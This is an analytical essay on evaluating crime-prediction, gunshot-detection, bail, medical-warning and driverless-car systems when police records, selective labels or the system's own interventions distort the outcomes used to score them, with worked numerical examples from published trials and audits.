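Police in Atlanta piloted PredPol in two zones in 2013. Crime fell by 8% and 9% in those zones and rose in the others, according to R Street, a think tank. But the two zones may have differed from the rest. For example, crime there may have just peaked and been about to fall anyway. Randomly choosing which districts or days use the tool deals with this problem, because with enough districts or days, those with and without the tool will be alike on average.

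A field trial can also measure a tool's effect when police records miss a lot of crime. Suppose two groups of districts would each have 1,000 burglaries, and a new tool prevents 100 in one group. If police record half of the burglaries in both groups, the records show 450 against 500, which correctly implies a 10% fall.

A trial can mismeasure a tool's effect if the tool changes how crimes get recorded. Suppose burglaries fall from 1,000 to 900 and police normally record half of them, so the recorded count should fall 10%, from 500 to 450. If extra patrols make residents readier to report burglaries, and 55% now enter the record, the count is 495 and the fall looks like 1%. If instead a commander who wants the tool to succeed files 45 of the 450 burglaries as lost property, the fall looks like 19%. Random assignment fixes neither error, but keeping the people who record crime from knowing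 which group they are in helps.

### Los Angeles and Kent

In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) compared PredPol's algorithm with human crime analysts. They first tested accuracy on days when officers were not patrolling the boxes being scored. For each shift, the algorithm and an analyst each chose 20 boxes per division.

| Division | Recorded crime in the algorithm's boxes | Recorded crime in the analyst's boxes | Share of land in the boxes |
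|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.11% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.12% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

This is good evidence that the algorithm predicted recorded crime better than these analysts did. The analysts did no better than a simple map of the past week's crimes.

Only the 510-day randomized trial in Los Angeles tested whether the maps reduced crime. Mohler and colleagues report that patrols using the algorithm's maps cut crime by 7.4%, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect. Brantingham and colleagues later used the same trial to study racial bias in arrests.

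The researchers derived the 7.4% from how the number of crimes varied with the minutes officers spent in the boxes, not from comparing the two kinds of day. On the algorithm's days, 1,000 extra minutes were associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have about 58. But the minutes were not randomly assigned. Officers went to the boxes when they had time to spare, and they have less spare time on days with many crimes. More patrolling would therefore be associated with less crime even if the patrols deterred nobody.

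That bias should affect both kinds of day, so comparing them would largely remove it. On the analysts' days, 1,000 extra minutes were associated with about half a crime less. The difference between the two effects is 0.51 crimes, with a standard error of about 0.67, so it could easily be due to chance.

A simpler check is to count the crimes on each kind of day, which the figures in the study's accuracy tests make possible:

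| Division | Crimes on the algorithm's days | Crimes on the analyst's days |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 346 in 62 days (5.6 a day) | 347 in 62 days (5.6 a day) |
| North Hollywood | 611 in 70 days (8.7 a day) | 732 in 82 days (8.9 a day) |
| Southwest | 981 in 117 days (8.4 a day) | 986 in 117 days (8.4 a day) |

Crime was about 1% lower on the algorithm's days, after adjusting for the different numbers of days. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% lower to 5% higher, so the trial does not establish that the algorithm's maps reduced crime more than the analysts' maps. It might have missed a real benefit, especially if burglars scared off by patrols one day also stayed away the next. The trial also had no days without a map, so it can't show whether either map was better than ordinary patrol.

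Two of the seven authors co-founded PredPol, and five held stock in it. That is a reason to give more weight to the plain count of crimes than to an analysis that required more choices, though it doesn't make their numbers wrong. The trial's great strength is that neither officers nor their commanders knew whose map they had, so none of them could have favoured the algorithm by recording crimes as less serious on the days its maps were used.

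### Shreveport and Philadelphia

In 2012 police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a trial of a model they had developed, which marked blocks likely to have a property crime within the next month. Three districts sent overtime patrols to the marked blocks, and three sent them to places where crimes had already clustered. RAND, a research organisation, found in its *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) that property crime did not fall significantly more in the districts with predictions than in the other three.

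With only three matched pairs of districts, the trial had little chance of finding an effect. Researchers randomly chose one district in each pair to receive predictions. Even if all three had done better than their partners, that would happen by luck one time in eight.

The districts also used the predictions differently. Two of them, under one command, had dedicated patrols that questioned people and followed up recent crimes. In the third, officers also answered ordinary calls. The monthly meetings meant to set a common strategy never took place, and the hours worked fell by more than 60% over the trial. In the first four months, property crime in the first two districts fell 35% relative to their control districts, but the improvement did not last. The effort may have reduced crime while it continued, but when a trial's results are split by period and command, one part will often look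 good by chance.

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, had 20 districts and no financial stake in the software, which was called HunchLab. It picked three small squares a day in each district. Chance put five districts in each of four groups:

- officers heard about the squares at roll call
- officers heard about them, and a marked car patrolled them
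- officers heard about them, and an unmarked car patrolled them
- officers carried on as usual, without the software

Over three months, property crime in and around the squares was 31% lower in the districts with marked cars than in the control districts. The 95% interval runs from 73% lower to 78% higher. Ratcliffe's summary, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, reports a reduction of about three crimes per district over the whole period. Filing three reports under another heading in each of five districts would have produced the entire effect. Nobody has alleged that this happened, but these districts, unlike those in Los Angeles, could tell which group they were in.

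A second phase tested the same responses on violent crime. Counts were 24% higher with marked cars and 56% higher with roll-call briefings than in the control districts, but these differences could also easily be due to chance. An evaluator who credits the cars with the fall in property crime can't consistently dismiss the rise in violence as noise.

Even a clear fall would not have shown that the predictions helped, because no district sent a dedicated car to squares chosen some other way. The car alone could have caused the fall. Shreveport's design was a better test of the predictions, because both groups had overtime patrols and differed mainly in how they chose places.

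R Street cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met the strongest standard of evidence. At the National Academies workshop on predictive policing, several speakers proposed an independent body, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, to test such tools before police adopt them.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

In March 2013, Chicago police gave district commanders a list of 426 people whom an algorithm and police staff had identified as at high risk of gun violence. The algorithm counted how often a person had been arrested alongside someone who later became a homicide victim, or alongside an associate of such a person. Commanders received almost no guidance on how to use the list, and most told officers to contact the people on it.

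The department refused to choose people at random, so *Predictions put into practice*, a RAND study (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. The study weighted the comparison group to match on age, arrests and other characteristics. The match was imperfect because people on the list still had higher risk scores, which the researchers adjusted for, and because police had used their own intelligence information to choose some of them.

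Over the following year, people on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed than the matched comparison group. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but this estimate is based on only nine arrests among people on the list and five in the comparison group.

Saunders and colleagues offer an explanation for the arrests that came from the police, who said officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. Without that explanation, the arrests might suggest that the algorithm was good at finding shooters, or that police attention provoked violence. But if officers used the list this way, it helped produce the arrests, which are then weak evidence of who fired. The arrests may still have been correct, but an evaluator could not use them to score the prediction. Whether someone was shot is a better test, because that doesn't depend on whom detectives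 suspect.

Homicide was the better outcome measure, but it was also much rarer. Three of the 426 people were killed in the year, so even a programme that halved their risk would have prevented only one or two deaths. Those three made up less than 1% of the city's 405 homicide victims.

The researchers also found that monthly homicides across the whole city fell by about four after the list appeared. But when they repeated the analysis using each of the six previous months as a hypothetical start date, they found a larger fall every time, so the decline had started before the list.

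The developers improved the algorithm and later reported that 29% of the top 400 people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If "involved" includes arrests, that figure has the same weakness. Chicago ended the programme in 2019. R Street reports that the city's inspector general had criticized the programme's unreliable scores and its use of arrests that never led to a conviction.

### Plainfield: how low is a low hit rate?

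In 2023 the news organisation The Markup checked about 23,600 predictions that PredPol's successor, Geolitica, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, against crimes later reported to police. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below 0.5%.

A Plainfield police captain told The Markup that officers had barely used the predictions, which weakens any claim by vendors that the predictions failed because patrols prevented the crimes. Unreported crime doesn't explain the low success rate either. If victims reported only half of all crimes, the true rate would still be under about 1%.

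But the algorithm that beat the analysts in Los Angeles would also score badly on this measure. In the Southwest division it picked 40 boxes a day for 117 days, or 4,680 in all, and 46 crimes occurred inside them, a rate of about 1%. Boxes chosen at random would have contained around 10 crimes, or 0.2%. Any method will have a low hit rate when the boxes are the size of a city block and the time window is one shift.

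To judge Geolitica, an evaluator would need to know how many Plainfield crimes random boxes, or a map of the previous year's crimes, would have predicted. The low rate still matters to a police chief because an officer sent to a predicted box will almost never find a crime in progress, so the case for sending officers there depends on deterrence.

### ShotSpotter: 97% or 13%?

ShotSpotter uses microphones on buildings and street lights to detect gunfire. Software picks out likely shots, a human reviewer listens to the recording, and the system alerts the police. Its maker, now called SoundThinking, advertises 97% accuracy. City auditors have published much lower figures:

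- Chicago's Office of Inspector General (2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. Leaving out alerts for which police recorded no result raises this to 10.9%.
- New York's comptroller (2024) found that police confirmed a shooting after 8% to 20% of alerts in the months sampled. In June 2023 they confirmed 122 of 940, or 13%.

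The company's figure relies on customers to report errors. An alert counts as correct unless a police department says otherwise. An invented set of 1,000 alerts shows how the same events can give both results:

| What happens after the alert | Alerts | Company's count | Auditor's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police find casings, a victim or a witness | 130 | Correct | Confirmed |
| Police find nothing and don't report an error | 840 | Correct | Not confirmed |
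| Police report an error | 30 | Wrong | Not confirmed |

The company's figure is 97% and the auditor's is 13%. Both are shares of all alerts, so they differ only in how they count the 840 unresolved ones. The company counts them all as gunfire, while reading the auditor's figure as an accuracy rate means counting them all as false alarms. Based on the record alone, the true share of gunfire could be anywhere between 13% and 97%. Contamination bounds give a similar kind of range when labels have been altered.

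The company hired a consulting firm, Edgeworth Analytics, to check its figure. Edgeworth reported that the figure did not depend much on how readily different customers complained. But comparing customers can't reveal errors that none of them notice. An officer who finds an empty street can't tell whether the noise was a gun or a firework, and has little reason to report a possible error.

SoundThinking replied to both audits that a lack of evidence does not mean there was no shooting. This is a fair point, because revolvers don't eject casings, people fire from moving cars, and officers searching in the dark miss things. If 97% of New York's alerts in June 2023 were real gunfire, police must have found evidence at only about 13% of real shootings. A city could test this by checking how often officers find evidence after gunfire captured on camera. If they find it 40% of the time, and if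 shootings not caught on camera are equally easy to confirm, about a third of the alerts were real (13% / 40%).

Accurate alerts would not show whether ShotSpotter reduces violence. Doucette and co-authors (2021) studied 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 and found that ShotSpotter had no significant effect on gun homicides. Their study was not randomized, and it could have missed a local benefit because counties are much larger than the areas the microphones cover. Alerts can also do harm whether or not they are accurate. Chicago's inspector general found that some officers cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching people there.

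### When police downgrade crimes

CompStat, a management system that New York's police introduced in 1994 and many other departments copied, requires commanders to answer for their precincts' crime figures at regular meetings. A commander who can't reduce robberies can lower the recorded number by having officers file some of them as thefts.

In a survey by the criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman, more than 100 retired senior New York officers said that pressure to reduce crime had led to manipulated figures. Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct, secretly recorded his superiors, and an internal investigation later confirmed that the precinct had under-reported crime. In Los Angeles, the police department's inspector general found in 2015 that a correct count of aggravated assaults from 2008 to 2014 would have been about 36% higher than the reported count. The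 PredPol trial took place during those years, but it counted burglaries and vehicle crimes, so this finding doesn't directly undermine it. A similar trial using assaults would have relied on badly inaccurate data.

The dispute over Washington's crime figures is unresolved. The city reported that violent crime fell by 35% in 2024, while FBI data showed a 9% fall, partly because the two use different definitions. In December 2025, the US attorney's office found that police had misclassified crimes, based on nearly 6,000 police reports. The inspector general's later audit did not establish how many reports were wrong.

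If violent crime had not fallen at all in 2024, police would have had to remove 35% of it from the count to produce the reported drop, on top of whatever they were already removing in 2023. If it had really fallen by 20%, they would have had to remove about 19%. Homicides, which are much harder to hide, fell from 274 in 2023 to 187 in 2024 and 126 in 2025, so lethal violence very likely did fall substantially. But the homicide figures can't show whether assaults fell by 35% or by much less.

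Downgrading can also distort the predictions of software that learns from the records. PredPol ranks boxes by their past incidents, so if police remove the same share of crimes everywhere, every score falls by about the same proportion and the ranking hardly changes. The city's crime trend looks better, but patrols go to the same places. If downgrading is uneven, a few reports can change which boxes make the list. Suppose a box has 12 recorded burglaries in a year and the highest-ranked box that misses the list has 10. Downgrading three of the 12 would give the second box the first one's place, if the burglaries are spread similarly over the year. Los Angeles's Southwest division had about 1,500 boxes and roughly 3,000 of the targeted crimes a year, an average of two per box, so a few reports could often decide which boxes officers visited.

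### Which outcomes are hardest to falsify?

An evaluator who doubts the crime reports can look for an outcome recorded by someone other than the police. The table ranks common choices roughly from hardest to easiest for police to falsify. Homicides rank above victim surveys and hospital records, even though those sources are more independent of the police, because a dead body is very hard to explain away.

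| Outcome | Who records it | How it could be distorted | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicides | Police, alongside a medical examiner or coroner | Classing a killing as an accident or an unexplained death | Rare |
| Hospital treatment for violent injuries | Clinicians | Coding an assault as an accident | Omits property crime and people who avoid hospitals |
| Victim surveys | Interviewers | Respondents forget or conceal crimes | Too few interviews to measure a neighbourhood |
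| Emergency calls | Dispatchers, usually before police arrive | Merging or recoding calls | Depends on people's willingness to call |
| Police crime reports | Officers and supervisors | Refusing, downgrading or dismissing complaints | Depends on both victims and police |
| Arrests | Officers | Making more or fewer of them | Measures police activity as much as crime |

Even homicide counts can be inaccurate. *Chicago* magazine reported in 2014 that it had found ten people killed in 2013 whose deaths police had not counted as homicides. That is about 2% of the city's total, not enough to create a large false trend.

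Outcomes that are recorded more reliably tend to be rarer, which makes them less useful in a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.4% fall, the figure claimed for Los Angeles, a trial needs about 2,700 crimes in each of two groups, assuming crimes vary only as much as chance implies. With Washington's 126 homicides a year, the trial would take more than 40 years. Burglary leaves no hospital record, so evaluators often have to choose between emergency calls and police reports.

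Evaluators can check a common but doubtful outcome against a rarer one that is recorded more reliably. If recorded gun assaults halve while hospitals treat as many gunshot victims as before, there is reason to doubt the police record. Shooters' aim or the mix of assaults may have changed instead, but an auditor can use the comparison to choose which reports to reread. In a trial, the auditor could reread a random sample from every district without knowing which districts had the tool.

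More data from the same source won't show whether police records are accurate. *How The Crime Data Battle Was Won* (Asher, 2026) describes monthly counts from 590 American police agencies covering about 120 million people, and FBI updates that are now also monthly. These let researchers spot national trends many months earlier. But the FBI's monthly updates are unaudited, and both sets of figures start as police reports. If a sergeant changes a robbery to a theft before the report leaves the station, both sets will contain the same error.

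## How can a system be judged when its decisions hide or change the outcome?

*The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 study of bail by Himabindu Lakkaraju and co-authors, gave researchers a name for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants and refused borrowers. In other cases the outcome is recorded, but the decision has already changed it, as when doctors act on a warning and prevent the emergency.

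### What bail records leave out

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, give the example of a gang tattoo that a judge can see but the data omit. Suppose that 1,000 young defendants look identical in the data:

| | Defendants | Would miss court if released | Judges' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tattoo | 800 | 80 (10%) | Release |
| Tattoo | 200 | 120 (60%) | Jail |
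| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | |

The record shows that 80 of the 800 released defendants missed court. Software trained on it will predict a 10% risk for every young defendant, and a test on released defendants will confirm that figure. If the court then trusts the software and releases all 1,000, twice as many as predicted will miss court.

The software can also rank people in the wrong order. Suppose older defendants have a 15% risk and judges know nothing about them beyond the data. The software will rate the young defendants as safer, at 10%, when their true risk is 20%. Collecting more records of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

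Jailing people also hides false alarms. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) uses a 3% rate of violent re-arrest before trial. At that rate, 30 of 1,000 defendants would be re-arrested for violence if released. A tool with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would flag 24 of those 30, along with 97 of the other 970. If judges jailed everyone it flagged, none of those 97 mistakes would appear in the record. For even half of its flags to be right, the tool's recall would have to be at least 32 times its false-positive rate.

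The simplest remedy is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded details. This works only if judges don't act on relevant facts missing from the data. In the tattoo example, that assumption would put the jailed defendants' risk at 10% instead of 60%. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* describes how standard adjustments often fail even without such hidden facts. For example, if judges always jail a certain kind of defendant, there are no similar released defendants to compare them with. The study proposes using experts' consistent decisions to help fill the gap, which makes sense only where experts who agree are usually right.

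### Comparing lenient and strict judges

In New York City, the judge who hears a bail case is largely whoever happens to be working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues used this to compare judges with an algorithm, in a method known as contraction:

1. Take the cases of the most lenient fifth of judges, who released 82.9% of defendants.
2. Rank the defendants they released by the algorithm's predicted risk.
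3. Suppose that the riskiest of them had gone to jail instead, continuing down the ranking until the release rate matches that of a stricter group of judges.
4. Count the missed court dates among those still free, and compare the total with the stricter judges' actual results.

The most lenient fifth of judges released every defendant the algorithm ranked, so the outcomes needed to test its choices are on record. The second most lenient fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. Jailing the same additional number in order of predicted risk, starting with the highest, would have cut missed dates by 20.1%. The algorithm could have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth did.

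Contraction assumes that released defendants with the same predicted risk are equally risky, whichever judges released them. If lenient judges were better at noticing signs of risk missing from the data, such as tattoos, the people they released would be safer than the data suggest, and the algorithm would get credit for the judges' skill. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a model only on people whom the lenient judges had released. Its predictions were about right for people released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had been more skilled, those predictions would have been too low.

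Other comparisons of judges need a stronger assumption, that a stricter judge is stricter with every kind of person. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented example from negligence cases. One judge finds 59% of people liable, including 5% of those who had been careful. Another finds 51% liable, including 45% of the careful people. The second judge is more lenient overall but much harsher on careful people, so a study that treated the two as differing only in strictness could reach the wrong conclusion.

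Contraction can test only a policy of jailing more people. To test letting the algorithm decide every case, researchers need outcomes for defendants whom judges jailed but the algorithm would release. Kleinberg and colleagues first estimated these from the outcomes of similar defendants who were released. They estimated that the algorithm could cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by 42.0% without increasing missed dates. They often call these reductions in "crime", but in the New York results "crime" means failure to appear, the only risk that state law let judges consider.

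The worst case for the algorithm is that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. Even then, it would have cut missed court dates by about 14% or jailing by about 19%, which are 58.3% and 44.2% of the original gains. The advantage survives because most of it comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges released, and whose outcomes are therefore known. Judges released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

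These figures assume that judges would follow the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than random. So having information the algorithm lacks doesn't seem to help most judges, though a minority may use it well.

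### Deciding some cases at random

An organisation can learn about the cases it normally rejects by accepting a few of them at random. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications and approves 6,000, of which 300 default. It would normally refuse the other 4,000, but it lends to 80 of them chosen by lottery. If 20 of the 80 default, the bank can estimate that 25% of the refused applicants, or 1,000 people, would have defaulted. Its usual rules catch about 1,000 of 1,300 defaulters, a recall of 77%. To test a new credit score on all 10,000 applicants, the bank would count each lottery loan 50 times, since each represents 50 refused applicants.

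The lender ends up with 20 bad loans and still has only a rough estimate. With 80 loans, the default rate among refused applicants could be between about 15% and 35%. The method also depends on loan officers approving everyone the lottery selects. If they veto the applicants who worry them most, the sample is no longer random and the estimate will probably be too low.

A court can't release murder suspects at random to find out what they would do. It could randomize release in borderline cases, but would then learn only about borderline defendants. Eli Ben-Michael and co-authors developed another option, which is to randomize whether the judge sees the algorithm's recommendation. This can show whether recommendations improve decisions without making anyone's freedom depend directly on a lottery. But judges still jail some defendants in both groups, so what those defendants would have done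 if released remains hidden.

### Bounds when judges know more than the data

When nobody can randomize, an evaluator can limit how different the hidden cases might be and calculate the range of possible results, as with deliberately altered labels. In the tattoo example, 10% of released defendants missed court:

| Assumed risk of jailed defendants | Range for the jailed | Range for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
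| Same as those released | 10% | 10% |
| Up to 3 times as high | 10–30% | 10–14% |
| Up to 6 times as high | 10–60% | 10–20% |
| Anything is possible | 0–100% | 8–28% |

The true figure is 20%, so an evaluator who chose a limit of three would report a range that excludes it.

Data from a more lenient judge can narrow the range without any guess about hidden risk. Suppose another judge hears 1,000 similar defendants and releases 950, of whom 170 miss court. If all 1,000 had been released, between 170 and 220 would have missed court, or 17% to 22%. That rules out the software's prediction of 10%. The two judges must hear similar defendants for this calculation to work, but they don't have to be equally skilled.

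*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) turns this reasoning into a general method for calculating ranges for recall, false-positive rates and other measures. The limits of these ranges can come from differences between judges or from a related outcome, such as whether an applicant defaulted on another loan.

Rambachan and colleagues tried their method on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored hidden facts suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The researchers calculated a "breakdown" level, which is how much funded and unfunded applicants would have to differ because of hidden facts before that gap in accuracy could disappear. People who know the bank can then judge whether hidden facts are likely to matter that much.

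More recent work still needs assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only ranges when judges see more information than the algorithm does. To get exact values, it assumes that the recorded data account for any difference between people with known and unknown outcomes, and that every kind of person has some chance of a known outcome.

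As with altered labels, the range can be much narrower when two ways of deciding are being compared, because only the cases where they disagree matter. Suppose doctors test 300 of 1,000 patients for a disease, and software would also test 300, including 200 of the same people. Outcomes are known only for the 300 patients the doctors tested.

- Doctors and software agree on 800 patients: the 200 both would test and the 600 neither would test.
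- Of the 100 patients only the doctors tested, 30 were sick. The doctors were right about 30 and the software about 70.
- Nobody knows how many of the 100 patients only the software would test are sick.

If none of those last 100 are sick, the software's accuracy is 6 percentage points lower than the doctors'. If all of them are, it is 14 points higher. Calculating separate accuracy ranges for the software and the doctors and then subtracting would give a wider range, from −66 to +74 points. The software is more accurate if more than 30 of the 100 are sick, and testing a random sample of them could show whether that is the case.

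Guerdan and colleagues developed this approach in their 2024 study of decision policies and applied it to about 48,000 records from a health-care programme. They compared enrolment by an algorithm alone with enrolment by doctors who used the algorithm. Under their assumption about hidden facts, the algorithm alone was worse at choosing whom to leave out, in every patient group except white patients under 65. Separate ranges could establish this only for patients aged 65 and over. The data were a synthetic copy of real records, and the researchers don't treat the result as conclusive about the programme.

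### Warnings that prevent the event

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients will have an emergency unless doctors intervene. Software flags 80 of them, along with 90 of the 900 who are in no danger. Its true recall is 80%, and its true precision is 47%. But the measured figures depend on how well doctors treat the patients it flags:

| Emergencies prevented | Measured recall | Measured precision |
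|---|---|---|
| 0 of 80 | 80% | 47% |
| 40 of 80 | 67% | 24% |
| 60 of 80 | 50% | 12% |
| 80 of 80 | 0% | 0% |

If a hospital prevents the harm predicted by every warning, all the warnings will look false in its records. If developers retrain the warning software on those records, it will learn that patients like the ones it flagged are safe, and it may stop flagging them.

Evaluators should score the software on what would have happened to patients without the extra treatment its warnings prompt. The hospital could record the warnings for a few months without showing them to staff, though doctors would still treat some patients on their own judgement. Once staff see the warnings, hiding some of them at random may be hard to justify.

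Even a correct estimate of the risk without treatment doesn't show who would benefit from treatment. Two patients might each have a 40% risk if untreated, but treatment might lower one patient's risk to 5% and the other's only to 38%. *Triage Score* (2026) therefore proposes scoring people by their likely outcomes both with and without treatment. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so these scores depend on further assumptions.

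### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of predictions that change their own outcomes, which it calls performative. For example, patrols may deter a predicted crime. In the paper's example, a bank charges more interest to a borrower it considers risky, which makes default more likely. In this theory, each model θ (theta) produces its own data, D(θ), whereas the usual theory of machine learning tests models on a fixed set of outcomes. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data it produces.

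They illustrate this with a biased coin, but the same mathematics applies to a bank with equal numbers of risky and safe borrowers. If everyone pays the same interest, 70% of the risky borrowers and 30% of the safe ones default. If the bank instead sets interest by predicted risk, every 10 points of predicted risk above 50% raises the risky borrowers' default rate by 2 points, and every 10 points below 50% lowers the safe borrowers' rate by 2 points.

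A model trained on the old data predicts 70% for risky borrowers, but once the bank uses it, 74% of them default. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, and 74.8% default. The process settles at 75%, where the prediction and the outcome match:

| Model | Predicted default, risky borrowers | Actual default, risky borrowers | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
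| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce. In this example, the optimal model's predictions are too extreme, but it still has the lowest error because its interest rates push risky borrowers towards default and safe ones towards repayment, which makes both groups easier to predict.

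Stability therefore doesn't guarantee the lowest possible error, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. Neither stability nor optimality means that a model is good for the people it scores. In this example, risky borrowers default more often under the stable and optimal models than they would if everyone paid the same interest. Similarly, a crime forecast can be stable because police mostly record crime where it sends them.

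Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex and the data isn't too sensitive to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

An evaluator can check a model's stability using the data the model has produced. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that checking optimality requires a comparison with the data a different model would have produced. The bank's existing loan records don't contain that data, but the bank could get some of it by trying different interest rates on randomly chosen customers.

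### Police predictions of domestic abuse

Police in England and Wales have to predict which domestic abuse cases will lead to serious further violence. Officers ask a fixed set of 28 questions, known as DASH, then use the answers and their own judgement to classify the case as standard, medium or high risk. Victims in high-risk cases receive protective services. If those services prevent an attack, the officer's correct prediction looks like a false alarm.

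Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026), in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, had to correct for this without comparing lenient and strict officers, because police forces don't assign officers to incidents at random. Grogger (2024), in *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, outlines their method:

1. A causal forest, a machine-learning method for estimating how an intervention's effect varies between cases, estimates how much intervening changed the risk of further violence in each kind of case.
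2. The researchers combine this estimate with the recorded outcome to work out what would probably have happened without the intervention.
3. They score officers' predictions against those estimated outcomes.

Suppose 920 of 1,000 protected cases had no further violence, and the forest estimates that protection lowered the risk by 2 percentage points. About 20 of those 920 apparent false alarms would then count as correct predictions.

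The correction improved officers' scores, as expected, but their accuracy remained low. For some predictions it was worse than chance.

In uncorrected data from about 154,000 incidents in Greater Manchester between 2014 and 2019, the AUC was 0.515, barely better than guessing. In 88.8% of the cases where serious violence or a sexual offence followed within a year, officers had not classified the case as high risk. A rough calculation suggests that successful prevention can't explain most of these poor results. For every 1,000 cases with recorded further violence, officers had classified 112 as high risk. If they had identified half of the cases heading for violence, there would have to be another 776 high-risk cases in which protection prevented it, a success rate of 87% among the high-risk cases heading for violence. But *Criminal charges, risk assessment and violent recidivism in cases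 of domestic abuse* found that the risk-assessment process had no discernible effect on violent reoffending. Pressing charges did reduce it, by about 5 percentage points or 40%, according to Grogger.

These figures measure later violence by further calls to the police, so they miss violence that nobody reported. Protective services might also make victims more willing to call, which would hide some of the services' benefit. The correction also assumes that the data include everything that affected both the intervention and the later violence. Grogger and colleagues found that more skilled officers improve their predictions with information that the questionnaire doesn't capture. If other police records don't capture it either, the corrected scores could be wrong.

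Statistical models that used the criminal and abuse histories of the people involved predicted better than the officers, with an AUC of 0.64, but this figure is also uncorrected.

### Correcting for hidden, altered and wrongly recorded outcomes together

Protection can change both the amount of violence and how much of it the police hear about. The joint correction Guerdan and colleagues proposed in 2023 is meant for problems like this. In their example, a patient outside a care programme has a heart attack that nobody diagnoses. Enrolling the patient would have prevented the heart attack, but closer monitoring would have led to a false diagnosis of one. The record would be wrong under either decision, in opposite directions.

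The correction requires the record's miss and false-entry rates for people who receive the intervention and, separately, for people who don't. An evaluator could estimate these rates by checking a random sample from each group. Otherwise, the evaluator needs two facts about each group that determine the rates, such as how common the condition really is and that some patients certainly don't have it. Suppose a trial establishes that 20% of enrolled patients have a condition, but the record shows it in 23%. If the record wrongly shows the condition in 10% of patients who don't have it, false entries make up 8 of those 23 percentage points. The other 15 points are real cases, so the record misses a quarter of real cases.

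Guerdan and colleagues tested several such assumptions using data from a 2008 lottery for public health insurance in Oregon, after adding label errors at known rates. The correction worked poorly under the assumption that some patients were certain to be diagnosed with a chronic condition, because the highest estimated risk was only about 85%. It worked well with the true overall rate and the assumption that some patients had no risk.

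On fully simulated data, the correction gave 73% to 75% accuracy when it used the true error rates, close to the 77% achievable with perfect labels. When it had to estimate the error rates, accuracy fell to between 65% and 69%. A simpler model that allowed for the effect of treatment but ignored label errors was 75% accurate when the miss and false-entry rates were both 20%, but only 51% accurate when the record missed 40% of positives and had no false entries. Correcting for label errors with estimated rates may therefore be better or worse than ignoring them, depending on the true rates.

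## What happens when a company keeps the record of its own system's failures?

Companies that operate AI systems often hold most of the evidence about how those systems fail, and they can choose how to count it. ShotSpotter's maker, for example, counted unresolved alerts as correct. Driverless cars are hard to compare with human drivers because their sensors record almost every bump, while many human drivers' crashes never reach any database. Health insurers usually learn that a denial was wrong only if the patient appeals, and most patients don't.

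### Crashes that people don't report

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026, Fortune) reports the company's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Waymo's website gives the underlying rates as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. That works out to about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023.

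The two rates come from very different records. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required operators of driverless cars to report their crashes, and until June 2025 that included almost any contact. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) shows that the company logs even events such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. Human drivers' crashes normally enter the data only if police file a report, and NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property are never reported to police.

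Waymo therefore adjusts the human rate:

1. It counts the vehicles in police-reported injury crashes in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways, and divides by the miles that people drove there.
2. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile. This gives about 2.56 per million miles.
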